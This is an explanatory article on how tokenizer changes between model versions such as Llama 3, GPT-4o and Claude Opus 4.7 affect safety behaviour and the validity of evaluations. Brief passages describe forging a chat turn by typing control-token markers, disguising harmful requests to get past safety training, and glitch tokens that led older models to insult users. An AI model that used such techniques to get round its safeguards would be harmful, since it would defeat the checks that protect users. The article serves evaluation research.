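# Tokenizer changes between language model versions: effects on safety behaviour and on the validity of evaluations

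## What is a tokenizer, and what changes when a new model version gets a different one?

A tokenizer is the program that turns text into a sequence of tokens for a language model, and turns the model's tokens back into text. A token may be a word, part of a word, a single character or a single byte. The model receives text as a list of numbers, one per token, rather than as letters, and it produces its output in the same form, one token at a time.

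Developers usually choose a tokenizer before they train a model and keep it through several versions, but they sometimes replace it. Meta did so between Llama 2 and Llama 3, OpenAI between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Anthropic with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. This concerns people who test model safety because how a model splits text might affect how it responds to a harmful request, and test results from the old version might no longer hold for the new one.

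### From text to numbers

Most tokenizers work in stages, starting with normalization. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, often allows more than one way to write the same thing. For example, "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by a combining accent, and the two look identical on a screen. A normalizer rewrites such variants into one form. Tokenizers differ in how much they normalize, and some don't do it at all.

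Next, pre-tokenization cuts the string into rough pieces, typically at spaces and punctuation, and the later stages never join text across those cuts. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how the choice of tokenizer affects language models, gives examples of how much these rules matter. Most tokenizers cut at spaces, so "New York" cannot become a single token, however often it appears. GPT-2's rules split "we'll" into "we" and "'ll", while those of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, let it stay whole. GPT-4's rules group digits in threes, so "1337" becomes "133" and "7"; other models treat each digit separately.

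The tokenizer then divides each piece into entries from its vocabulary, a fixed list of tokens. Developers usually build that list with byte-pair encoding. They start with single characters or bytes as the only tokens, find the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a body of text, and merge that pair into a new token. They repeat this until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size. The tokenizer applies the same merges, in the same order, to any new text.

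As a toy example of the procedure, suppose the text consists of "safe" five times, "safer" twice, "sat" three times and "life" twice, and the vocabulary starts as the 26 letters.

1. "s" and "a" stand together ten times (5 + 2 + 3), more than any other pair. The first merge makes the token "sa".
2. Now "f" and "e" lead, with nine (5 + 2 + 2). The second merge makes "fe".
3. "sa" and "fe" stand together seven times. The third merge makes "safe".

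The vocabulary now has 29 entries. When the tokenizer processes "safest", a word that did not appear in its training text, the three merges produce "safe", "s" and "t".

Suppose a second tokenizer is built by the same method from a text with "rest" four times, "test" three times and "list" twice. Its merges are "st" (nine), "est" (seven) and "rest" (four). It also ends with 29 entries, but it splits "safest" into four tokens instead of three ("s", "a", "f" and "est"), and none of them is "safe".

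Real vocabularies are much larger. Those Altıntaş and colleagues examined range from 259 entries, for a tokenizer that works on raw bytes, to more than 256,000. Among other algorithms, WordPiece picks the merges that make the training text most likely, and Unigram starts with a large pool of candidates and removes the least useful ones. With all of these algorithms, the vocabulary depends on the training text. A tokenizer built from web pages is more likely to have a token for the typo "teh" than one built from edited prose. T5, an older Google model, cannot represent a curly brace, which makes it a poor choice for many programming languages.

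Many newer tokenizers avoid such gaps by including all 256 byte values, so that any character can be encoded. In *Tokenizers deep dive*, Macijauskas ran a short greeting ending in an emoji through the Llama 3 tokenizer and got ten tokens. The tokenizer kept ordinary words whole, each with the preceding space attached, but split the emoji into three tokens, none of which is a character on its own.

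In the last step, the model uses each token's number to look up a row in its embedding table, a matrix with one row of learned values for each vocabulary entry. If the vocabulary has *V* entries and each row has *d* values, the table is *V* × *d*. To produce output, the model computes *V* scores, one for each token that could come next.

How a tokenizer splits a word can affect behaviour because it changes which learned tokens the model can reuse. Altıntaş and colleagues use the example of "dogs". If a tokenizer splits it into "dog" and "s", the model can reuse what it has learned about "dog" but must infer the plural from the combination. If "dogs" is one token, a single vector represents both the noun and its plural, and the model must learn that vector separately. Likewise, in the toy case, the first split of "safest" lets the model directly use what it has learned about the token "safe",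 while the second requires it to assemble the word from pieces.

### Four more terms

A text's **canonical tokenization** is the split that the model's own tokenizer produces. It is rarely the only possible split. The first toy vocabulary turns "safe" into a single token, but it also contains "sa", "fe" and each of the four letters. *Retokenization* means feeding the model one of the other valid sequences, which represents the same characters with different token numbers.

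**Fertility** is the average number of tokens per word. According to Google's *Count tokens for Gemini models*, 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words, a fertility of roughly 1.25 to 1.7. Fertility varies widely between languages.

**Control tokens** are reserved entries, each with its own number, that mark structure, such as the start of a user's turn. Ordinary text should never produce them. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, gives an example from Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, in which token 32001 opens the assistant's turn. If a user types the characters of that marker into a message, the tokenizer can be set to treat them as plain text and split them into six ordinary tokens. Many implementations don't do this, so a user can forge a turn by typing the marker.

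A model's **chat template** is the fixed arrangement of control tokens and text that wraps a conversation. Recent templates mark more than the turns in a conversation. For example, the tokenizer settings of one model derived from Google's Gemma 4 and hosted on Hugging Face include reserved tokens for tool calls, tool results and the model's thinking.

### What a safety evaluation measures

A safety evaluation gives a model inputs that might draw out harmful behaviour and scores its replies. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5*, the June 2026 announcement of that model, reports how well the model refuses malicious requests and resists prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. A broader automated audit checked for behaviours such as deception and cooperation with misuse.

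Safety evaluations often use two measures. The *refusal rate* is the share of requests that a model declines. The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests, altered to get past safety training, that it answers. Suppose an evaluator sends 200 plainly harmful requests and the model declines 190, so the refusal rate is 95%. The evaluator then disguises the same 200 requests, for example with misspellings or a fictional frame, and the model answers 30, so the attack success rate is 15%. A high refusal rate is desirable only for harmful requests, because a model that also declines harmless ones is unhelpful. Evaluators therefore often measure the refusal rate on both kinds of request.

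A result is *valid* if it measures what people take it to measure. Readers of that 95% will probably conclude that the model declines harmful requests in general, including ones outside the test. They would be wrong if the model had seen the test questions in training, or if the scoring program mistook evasive answers for refusals. They could also be wrong because the chat template had the wrong control tokens.

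The 95% is also valid only for the model version that was tested, and applying it to the next version requires a further inference. A new tokenizer makes that inference especially uncertain. Evaluators store their tests as text, but the model receives tokens, so the new version receives the same 200 requests, character for character, as different token sequences.

### What a replacement can alter

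Developers tend to announce a tokenizer's vocabulary size. It can grow for good reasons. When Google extended T5 to many languages as mT5, for example, the vocabulary went from 32,000 to 256,000 entries. But how a tokenizer will split a given word is hard to predict from size alone, as the two toy tokenizers show with their 29 entries each. The split depends on the merge rules, which in turn depend on the text the developer used to build them.

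The rules around the merges can change as well. A new version might split numbers into single digits where the old one grouped them, or treat runs of spaces differently, which matters in code because indentation carries meaning. It might also normalize accents and unusual characters that the old version left unchanged, so that two spellings that used to produce different tokens could now produce the same ones. The reverse could happen if the new version stops normalizing them.

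A new model version can change its control tokens while keeping the rest of the vocabulary. *tiktoken 3.7.1*, the Docs.rs page for a third-party token-counting package, lists DeepSeek V4 as using DeepSeek V3's vocabulary plus new control tokens, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 as doing the same with Kimi K2's. Ordinary prose is therefore tokenized as before, but a conversation wrapped in a chat template may not be.

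A new tokenizer can also change how many tokens the same text takes, which affects anything measured in tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide* tells developers moving from Haiku 4.5 that a given number of tokens holds less text, so an output limit tuned for the old model might cut off an equivalent answer. The same could happen in an evaluation with a fixed output limit.

Changing a model's tokenizer takes more than swapping one file for another. Row 5,000 of the embedding table holds what the model learned about the old token number 5,000, but in a new vocabulary that number belongs to a different string. A contributor to the Hugging Face forum thread *Doesn't gpt-oss use tiktoken?* says of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss that the mapping from text to token numbers is part of the model itself. With the wrong tokenizer, the model would receive something close to gibberish.

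A developer can keep the vectors of tokens that occur in both vocabularies and give them their new numbers. The remaining tokens have no vectors, so the developer has to train them or estimate them from the tokens' parts. Tokens that get too little training, known as glitch tokens, cause problems of their own. Even the vectors that carry over now appear in different sequences. In "safest", for example, the token "s" follows "safe" in the first toy vocabulary but comes first in the second. The rest of the network learned its patterns from the old sequences and has to adjust.

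Researchers can give a trained model a new vocabulary without starting from scratch, using methods known as tokenizer transplants. But a new tokenizer in a released model nearly always comes with new training, and developers tend to change the data, the length of training and the safety training at the same time. Altıntaş and colleagues think it would be "fraught" to compare the tokenizers of Qwen 3 and Llama 3 by comparing the two models, because too much else differs between them. The same is true of most pairs of successive versions.

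### The record so far

Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 with a vocabulary of 128,256 entries, up from about 32,000 in Llama 2, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3*. The larger vocabulary needs about 15% fewer tokens for the same text, according to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose comments Willison reports in *Andrej Karpathy's Llama 3 review*. Karpathy also noted that Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, against 2 trillion for Llama 2. The two totals use slightly different units. If the 15% saving held across the training data, Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would be nearly 18 trillion Llama 2 tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta also improved the quality of the data. The tokenizer is therefore only one of several possible reasons for any difference in behaviour between Llama 2 and Llama 3, and probably not the most likely one.

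The next month OpenAI released GPT-4o, with a vocabulary of about 200,000 entries, up from about 100,000 in GPT-4, as Willison noted at the time. *Hello GPT‑4o* (OpenAI, 2024) gives token counts for one short greeting in 20 languages. The count fell from 145 to 33 in Gujarati, from 90 to 31 in Hindi, from 53 to 26 in Arabic and from 34 to 24 in Chinese, but only from 27 to 24 in English. The Gujarati greeting took more than five times as many tokens as the English one with the old tokenizer, and about 1.4 times as many with the new one. One sentence per language is a tiny sample, and OpenAI chose the sentence, but its wording is unlikely to explain gaps that wide.

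When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 at the same price per token as Opus 4.6, it told users that the updated tokenizer improves how the model processes text, and that the same input could take roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the type of content. Within days, *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* (Willison, 2026) reported a case above that range. The Opus 4.7 system prompt, the standing instructions that Anthropic gives the model, took 5,039 tokens with the old tokenizer and 7,335 with the new one, a factor of 1.46. A 30-page PDF took only 1.08 times as many tokens.

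Anthropic made a similar announcement on 30 June 2026. In Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5* the company describes a "new tokenizer" that produces about 30% more tokens than that of Sonnet 4.6. Willison (2026), in *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5*, counted four longer documents on three models:

| Document | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 5 relative to Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
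| Universal Declaration of Human Rights, English | 2,356 | 3,347 | 3,341 | 1.42 |
| The same, Spanish | 3,572 | 4,753 | 4,747 | 1.33 |
| The same, Mandarin (simplified) | 3,334 | 3,366 | 3,360 | 1.01 |
| 4,279 lines of Python | 44,014 | 56,118 | 56,113 | 1.27 |

The increase in tokens for plain English prose is also above the top of Anthropic's range for Opus 4.7, while the count for Chinese hardly changes. The new tokenizer cuts English into smaller pieces and leaves Chinese about as it was. Outsiders cannot easily learn more, because these figures come from Anthropic's counting service, which returns totals but not where the text was split. Willison complained in 2024 that Anthropic had not published any tokenizer.

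The table also suggests that Sonnet 5's tokenizer was new only to the Sonnet line. Its counts differ from those of Opus 4.7 by five or six tokens on every document, regardless of length. A shared vocabulary with a slightly different wrapper around the message would produce this pattern. Anthropic has since confirmed this in the Haiku 5.5 guide, which describes a single tokenizer for "Claude 4.7 and later models". There seems to have been one tokenizer change, which reached Opus in April, Sonnet in June and Haiku with version 5.5.

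Later releases have kept the same tokenizer. Sonnet 5.5 uses the tokenizer of Sonnet 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*. Fable 5.2 uses that of Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*.

It is less clear which model had the new tokenizer first. Willison tentatively thought Opus 4.7 was the first Claude model with a changed tokenizer. But according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview share one tokenizer. If Fable 5 counts among the "later models", then Mythos Preview had the new tokenizer before Opus 4.7 did, because Anthropic had already given Mythos Preview to a limited group when it released Opus 4.7.

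These releases changed more than the tokenizer. Opus 4.7 follows instructions more literally than Opus 4.6 and thinks for longer at high effort settings, though Anthropic reported a similar safety profile overall. Haiku 5.5 thinks by default, no longer lets users set the temperature (which controls how random the output is), and rejects requests in which the user writes the opening of the model's reply. An evaluator who set the temperature or wrote the opening of the reply when testing Haiku 4.5 could not repeat the test exactly on Haiku 5.5, even if the tokenizer had stayed the same.

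By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-6 models still appear to use the ordinary vocabulary that the company introduced in May 2024. Willison reports an experiment by William Liu, who ran 31 test texts through seven models, from GPT-5.5 through the GPT-5.6 models to the GPT-6 family. All seven gave the same token count for each text, with a total of 44,794. Equal counts don't prove that the models split the texts identically, and OpenAI had not confirmed that the tokenizer was the same, but two different vocabularies would be very unlikely to give equal counts on all 31 texts. The third-party package on Docs.rs also lists a single encoding for OpenAI's main models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6.

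There is little evidence on whether Gemini's tokenizer has changed between versions. Google appears not to have announced a change, and it gives developers one rule of thumb for all Gemini models, about four characters per token. That rule is so approximate that it would still hold if the tokenizer had changed a fair amount.

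## Does changing only the tokenizer change how a model behaves?

Developers usually change the training, and sometimes the architecture, along with the tokenizer, so outsiders can't isolate the tokenizer's effect by comparing two released versions. They would need models that differ only in their tokenizers.

Researchers have come close to changing only the tokenizer in two ways. Some have trained the same model from scratch many times, with a different tokenizer each time. This is expensive, so the models are small. They have also had no safety training. Others have changed the vocabulary of a finished chat model. This is closer to the products people use, but the model needs more training to learn its new tokens, which also changes its behaviour.

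Even when researchers train models from scratch, they cannot change only the tokenizer. A larger vocabulary needs a larger embedding table, which makes the model larger. Tokenizers also differ in how much text each token covers, so training two models on the same number of tokens means training them on different amounts of text. Researchers have to decide which of these differences to accept when they design the experiment.

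### Fourteen models with different tokenizers

For TokSuite, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models with the same architecture but different existing tokenizers. Each model has about a billion parameters outside the embedding tables. Most of the tokenizers came from well-known models, such as GPT-2, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2. The set also includes ByT5's tokenizer, which works on raw bytes, and TokenMonster, which has only 32,000 entries learned from English text. Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens, with 40 billion in English and 15 billion each in Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi.

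A model's weights start as random numbers, and training runs that start from different numbers produce somewhat different models. To reduce this variation, Altıntaş and colleagues merged the 14 vocabularies into one list and gave each string on it a single starting vector. If "dog" is a token in both the GPT-2 and Llama vocabularies, the models using those vocabularies began training with the same vector for it.

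They then tested the models on about 5,000 items, built from a small number of easy questions such as "The capital of France is", each with several possible endings. They kept only questions that more than 70% of the models answered correctly. Native speakers translated the questions and wrote altered versions that a person would still understand, with typing errors, missing accents, informal spelling or unusual formatting. Smaller sets cover arithmetic and science. The software scores the given endings instead of having the model write an answer. It computes the probability the model assigns to each ending, adjusts for the ending's length in bytes, and counts the ending with the highest score as the model's choice.

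The main measure is the relative drop in accuracy:

(accuracy on original questions − accuracy on altered questions) ÷ accuracy on original questions

A model that falls from 90% to 72%, for example, has a drop of (0.90 − 0.72) ÷ 0.90 = 0.20. A drop of zero means the alterations made no difference, and a negative drop means the model did better on the altered questions.

The average drop across all kinds of alteration ranged from 0.17 with TokenMonster to 0.27 with Mistral's Tekken. It was 0.22 with the tokenizers of XGLM, BLOOM, ByT5 and Comma, and between 0.24 and 0.26 with the other eight, including those of GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2.

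TokenMonster's result is surprising because its vocabulary is small and entirely English, while most of the test is in other languages or unusual spellings. Altıntaş and colleagues think the reason is consistency. Many tokenizers have one token for "hello" and another for "hello" with a space in front. TokenMonster treats the two alike and limits how many ways the same word can be tokenized. But the TokenMonster model also did worse on the original questions, getting 88% of the English ones right, against 98% for the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer. A model that starts lower has less accuracy to lose before it reaches the level of guessing, so part of TokenMonster's advantage might come from the measure itself.

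The same caveat applies to another of their experiments. They converted the token predictions of the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer into byte predictions, without retraining it. The drop shrank from 0.26 to 0.17, matching TokenMonster's. The weights were the same, so some of the fragility must come from how the text was split into tokens. However, average accuracy on the original questions also fell, from 86% to 65%.

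### How much of the difference is chance?

Altıntaş and colleagues trained the Llama 3.2 version twice more, changing only the random starting weights. The three runs had drops of 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27. Nine of the 14 tokenizers fall within that range, so the order among those nine means very little. The four at 0.22 are slightly below it, and only TokenMonster is far outside.

Most of the differences they discuss are statistically significant. But the significance test compares the models question by question and doesn't account for how much retraining would change a model. They also report that the scores from the extra runs stay within their margins of error, which is another reason not to read much into a gap of one or two hundredths.

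The models also trained on different amounts of text, which could have affected the results. One hundred billion tokens correspond to about 100 gigabytes of text with ByT5's tokenizer, 278 with Comma's and 471 with Gemma 2's. Altıntaş and colleagues preferred this difference to training every model on the same text, because some models would then have trained for many more steps than others, and the length of training strongly affects performance.

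To check this choice, they retrained four of the models on identical text, the documents sampled in the original Llama 3.2 run. Comma's tokenizer turned this text into 170 billion tokens and Gemma 2's into 100 billion. The average drop across the four models barely changed, from 0.25 to 0.24, so the amount of text doesn't seem to explain the overall level of fragility. But Comma, which had been the most robust of the four with a drop of 0.22, now had a drop of 0.24, level with Gemma 2's and slightly larger than Llama's, so its earlier lead was probably chance. The check also left out the ByT5 model, which had seen by far the least text.

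Model size made little difference to how much performance dropped on altered text. With the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, the average drop was 0.26 at 300 million parameters, 0.26 at one billion and 0.22 at seven billion, while accuracy on the original questions rose from 78% to 93%. Because this experiment used a single tokenizer, it doesn't show whether the gaps between tokenizers would persist at seven billion parameters.

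Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the design of the tokenizer is the dominant influence on this kind of robustness, ahead of model size, training time and data. Their results for released models, which they tested on the same questions, make this hard to accept:

| Tokenizer | TokSuite model | Smaller released model | Larger released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.26 | Llama 3.2 1B: 0.21 | Llama 3.1 8B: 0.19 |
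| Gemma 2 | 0.26 | Gemma 2 2B: 0.17 | Gemma 2 9B: 0.13 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.26 | Qwen3 0.6B: 0.17 | Qwen3 8B: 0.11 |

In each row the tokenizer is the same, but the released models are more robust, by as much as 0.15. That is more than the whole range among the 14 tokenizers. Altıntaş and colleagues call the improvement modest and rightly warn that too many things differ for a firm conclusion. Gemma 2 2B, for example, was trained on 2 trillion tokens, about 20 times as many as its TokSuite counterpart. Still, more and better training can probably do at least as much for robustness as a good choice of tokenizer.

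They also tested several models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The drop did not change consistently after tuning. It fell from 0.21 to 0.16 for Llama 3.2 1B, rose from 0.17 to 0.19 for Llama 3.2 3B, and stayed at 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Ordinary benchmarks

TokSuite's questions are designed to be difficult for tokenizers to handle. On more conventional tests, the same models' scores differ less on average but can still differ widely on a single test. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (Lopardo, Salim and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the 14 models on a wide range of standard benchmarks. The best and worst models' average scores across the five languages were 4.5 percentage points apart. On one analogy benchmark, scores ranged from 36% to 82%.

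Safety scores often come from a single benchmark, so the larger figure is a reason for caution when comparing such scores between versions. But it is the most extreme of many results, and such results are partly due to chance.

Some of these differences may come from model size. The models are identical outside the embedding tables, but differences in vocabulary size make their totals range from 1.3 billion to 2.3 billion parameters. Models with larger vocabularies tended to score higher, although Lopardo and colleagues found a significant link only in Italian after correcting for testing five languages. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the models with the XGLM, BLOOM and Gemma 2 tokenizers all have vocabularies of about 256,000 entries but are spread across the ranking.

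Lopardo and colleagues tested whether nearly 30 measures of a tokenizer, including fertility, could predict how it affects a model. They used 159 models from three sets, and no measure worked reliably across sets, languages and tasks. A developer who wants to know how a new tokenizer changes behaviour therefore has to train a model with it and test that model.

TokSuite's tokenizers also differ in many ways at once, so a gap between two of them can't be traced to a single feature. To address this, Meister (2026), in *TokEval*, built 44 custom tokenizers that vary mainly in the algorithm, the pre-tokenization rules and the text used to learn the vocabulary. All have a vocabulary size of about 128,000. Meister trained a 1.27-billion-parameter model with each tokenizer, and with two existing ones for reference. Meister also trained a further set of models mostly on mathematics and code.

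The training budget for these models was also set in the opposite way to TokSuite's. *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026), which reanalysed the released models, reports that every model saw the same documents in the same order, so the number of training tokens varied from 9.0 to 10.5 billion. Parameter counts still ranged from 0.98 to 1.60 billion in the larger collection of runs used in the paper.

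The effects were mostly small. Five tokenizers built with the Unigram algorithm gave some of the best scores on a test of English grammar, between 82.4% and 84.1%, while one built with byte-pair encoding gave a middling score of about 81.5%. Meister retrained several configurations with new random seeds to see how much of this could be chance. On a programming benchmark, the gap between each model and the next in the ranking was smaller than the typical variation between repeat runs. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that scores on four benchmarks spread only 1.2 to 2.4 times as widely across tokenizers as expected from chance variation between runs.

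Meister therefore recommends using the results to rule out poor tokenizers, but not to choose among those with similar results. The tests did not cover following instructions or writing open-ended answers, which are what a chat model does when it refuses or complies.

### Truthfulness and bias

In *Beyond Text Compression*, Lotz, Lopes and colleagues (2025) report the from-scratch experiment closest to a safety test. They trained models with six existing tokenizers at two sizes, about 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters, all on the same English web text. Their benchmarks included TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with a popular falsehood, and CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two sentences. A CrowS-Pairs score of 50% would mean no overall preference.

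| Tokenizer | TruthfulQA, 350M | TruthfulQA, 2.7B | CrowS-Pairs, 350M | CrowS-Pairs, 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 38.5 | 36.0 | 63.9 | 67.1 |
| GPT-2 | 40.7 | 34.1 | 63.1 | 67.1 |
| GPT-NeoX | 37.4 | 34.0 | 62.4 | 66.9 |
| Falcon | 39.1 | 36.3 | 62.6 | 68.5 |
| GPT-4 | 39.5 | 37.3 | 59.3 | 62.5 |
| Aya 23 | 40.2 | 35.5 | 63.0 | 68.0 |

On TruthfulQA, the best and worst tokenizers are about three points apart at each model size, but the ranking changes between sizes. GPT-2's tokenizer ranks first among the small models and second to last among the large ones. If a tokenizer made a model more truthful, one would expect the effect to appear at both sizes.

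The model with GPT-4's tokenizer has the lowest bias score at both sizes, by 3.1 points among the small models and 4.4 among the large ones. This might be a real effect, because the two sentences in a pair often differ only in a name or the word for a group, and how a tokenizer splits that word could affect which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. But the evidence is weak, since there is only one model per tokenizer at each size. Even if the effect is real, it concerns the probabilities of given sentences, not what a model would write.

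Lotz and colleagues conclude that the tokenizer has a negligible effect on English tasks and a consistent effect on translation. After further training on translation, a small model with the multilingual Aya 23 tokenizer did better on average than the large model with GPT-2's tokenizer, despite having about a fifth as many parameters. The models' earlier training text was almost entirely English, so the tokenizer mattered most where they had the least training data. The effect of a tokenizer change on safety might therefore also be easier to find outside English.

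### Giving a trained model new tokens

Training from scratch is too expensive for most people, so some change the vocabulary of a finished model instead. The mildest kind of tokenizer transplant, vocabulary expansion, keeps all the old tokens and adds new ones. Developers mostly do this for languages that the old tokenizer cuts into very small pieces, because longer tokens make the model faster.

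Each new token needs a vector in the embedding table and another in the output layer. Developers commonly start each one as the average of the vectors for the old tokens that spelled the same string. For example, the first toy tokenizer described earlier splits "safest" into "safe", "s" and "t", so a new "safest" token would start with the average of those three tokens' vectors.

This average is only a rough guess because it ignores the order of the pieces. The same toy tokenizer splits "tea" and "eat" into the same three letters, so if both words became new tokens, they would start with identical vectors. Developers therefore train the model further on ordinary text, which makes the vectors of such tokens differ.

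Other methods borrow from a second model, the donor, that already has the token. They start from the tokens that both vocabularies share. They express the donor's vector for the new token as a weighted sum of its vectors for some of these shared tokens, and then apply the same weights to the receiving model's vectors for the same shared tokens:

donor's vector for the new token ≈ *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + …

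receiving model's new vector = *w*₁*b*₁ + *w*₂*b*₂ + …

Here *a*₁ and *b*₁ are the two models' vectors for the first shared token, and so on. Suppose the donor's vector for "safest" is close to 0.7 times its vector for "safe" plus 0.3 times its vector for "best". The receiving model's vector for "safest" is then set to 0.7 times its own vector for "safe" plus 0.3 times its own vector for "best". This method needs no training, and mergekit, a widely used toolkit for combining open models, includes a tool that works this way.

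The method assumes that the shared tokens have similar relations to one another in both models, which may not hold. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places*, tested 65 pairs of models and found that the same weights can put a token in very different positions in the two models, so a token with almost no effect in the donor can have a large effect in the receiving model. Developers therefore have to test transplanted tokens in the receiving model, even if tests of the donor found no problems.

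### Safety scores before and after a vocabulary change

Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, report truthfulness and toxicity scores for chat models before and after vocabulary expansion. They adapted Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to seven languages (Amharic, Bengali, Burmese, Gujarati, Sinhala, Tamil and Telugu), and the larger Qwen3 14B to three of these. They made a separate model for each language by adding 10,000 tokens to the vocabulary and training on about 500 million tokens of ordinary text. Training updated only the embedding table, the output layer, and the first two and last two layers of the network.

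They also gave the same models the same kind of further training without adding tokens. This control separates, at least roughly, the effect of the new vocabulary from that of the training. The table gives averages over the languages, in per cent. Higher is better in every row.

| Model and test | Original chat model | More training, old vocabulary | More training, new tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 36 | 53 | 56 |
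| Qwen2.5 7B, ToxiGen | 9 | 14 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ImplicitHate | 9 | 14 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, IFEval | 70 | 37 | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 36 | 46 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ToxiGen | 9 | 14 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ImplicitHate | 9 | 15 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 73 | 30 | 34 |
| Qwen3 14B, TruthfulQA | 62 | 70 | 72 |
| Qwen3 14B, ToxiGen | 11 | 11 | 26 |
| Qwen3 14B, ImplicitHate | 10 | 10 | 23 |
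| Qwen3 14B, IFEval | 65 | 61 | 55 |

Yamaguchi and colleagues used translated versions of ToxiGen and ImplicitHate, two collections of hateful and harmless sentences. The score reflects how often a model assigns a higher probability to harmless text than to harmful text. It improved in all three models, and more with the new tokens than without them. In Qwen3, the further training alone left both scores unchanged, and the new tokens more than doubled them.

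Some of this apparent safety gain from the new vocabulary may come from the measurement, because the score depends on the likelihood of whole sentences and a new vocabulary changes how many tokens each sentence takes. The absolute scores are also strange, since even the best one means that a chat model assigns the hateful text a higher likelihood about three times out of four. That probably reflects how these models predict text in Telugu or Amharic more than how they would answer a user.

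The results for truthfulness are less clear. In the two Qwen models, most of the gain came with the further training, and the new tokens added two or three points. In Llama, the new tokens seem to have lowered the score by 24 points, but the controls aren't trustworthy. These Llama models, retrained without new tokens, scored 0% in Amharic and Tamil and 94% in Sinhala. Truthfulness is unlikely to vary that much between languages. It is more likely that some of the models kept giving the same answer regardless of the question.

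IFEval, the only English test in the table, measures whether a model follows exact instructions, such as a word limit. Qwen2.5's score fell from 70% to 40% after the vocabulary expansion, but it also fell to 37% in the control, which was trained without the new tokens. In both of the smaller models, the training caused the drop. Without the control, readers would probably have attributed Qwen2.5's drop to the new tokens.

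Qwen3, by contrast, lost four points on IFEval from the training and another six with the new tokens. The gap is much larger on AlpacaEval, in which another model compares a chat model's English answers with GPT-4's. The original Qwen3 won 31% of these comparisons. After further training with the old vocabulary, the Bengali model won 24% and the Telugu model 27%, but with new tokens they won only 9% and 7%. The added tokens are mostly in other scripts, so the tokenizer still splits ordinary English much as it did before. The loss must therefore come mainly from changes to the weights during training. Adding tokens for one language can evidently make a model a worse assistant in another.

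Part of the damage involved the control tokens. Yamaguchi and colleagues removed the chat template for the further training because web pages aren't divided into turns. The control tokens kept their IDs, but their vectors could drift away from the values the rest of the network had been trained with.

Their remedy copies the control tokens' original vectors back into the model and blends the weights of its layers with those of the original chat model. The Llama models averaged 47% on IFEval with both steps, 39% without the copied vectors, and 34% without the blending. But the remedy also reversed some of the apparent safety gain. For Qwen2.5, the average ToxiGen score fell from 20% to 16%, because the original chat model had scored worst on this test.

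Yamaguchi and colleagues also cite earlier studies that found only a minor effect from expanding a vocabulary, or no clear trend from swapping one, but those studies looked at general performance. There is little evidence on safety beyond these three models. Vocabulary expansion is also a milder change than the one Anthropic made with Opus 4.7, because it keeps the old tokens and hardly affects English, whereas a full replacement changes the tokens in nearly every request.

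None of these experiments measured refusals, and no published study appears to have compared the refusal rates of safety-trained models that differ only in their tokenizer. Researchers could do this with the 14 TokSuite models, which are public, by giving them all the same safety training and the same harmful requests. Ideally, they would do several training runs per tokenizer, because chance accounts for much of the variation in existing results. Even a clear result might not carry over to current commercial models, which are far larger than the TokSuite models' roughly one billion parameters.

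## Why do some tokens make a model malfunction, and do the faults carry over to a new vocabulary?

Some tokens, known as glitch tokens, make a language model malfunction even when the request is trivial. They attracted wide attention in February 2023, when users asked OpenAI's models to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", a string with a leading space that had been a single token since GPT-2. According to a social media thread from that month, *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), ChatGPT reliably answered "distribute", and an older model, text-davinci-002, answered "disperse".

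In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Cooper and Watkins reported a set of tokens that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 malfunction. When asked about them, a model sometimes insulted the user. Many of the tokens also made GPT-3's answers vary at temperature 0, a setting at which the same prompt should always give the same answer. A commenter on the copy of the post on the discussion forum LessWrong tricked ChatGPT into writing a few of the token strings, but more often got evasion, insults or talk of security concerns.

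A follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, gives the share of strings that three open models could repeat. The test used 85 of the odd tokens, 100 ordinary English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits.

| Model | Odd tokens | English words | Nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-2 XL | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-J, a larger model that uses GPT-2's vocabulary, copied every nonsense string but only a fifth of the odd tokens. So neither the strings' lack of meaning nor the difficulty of copying explains the models' failures.

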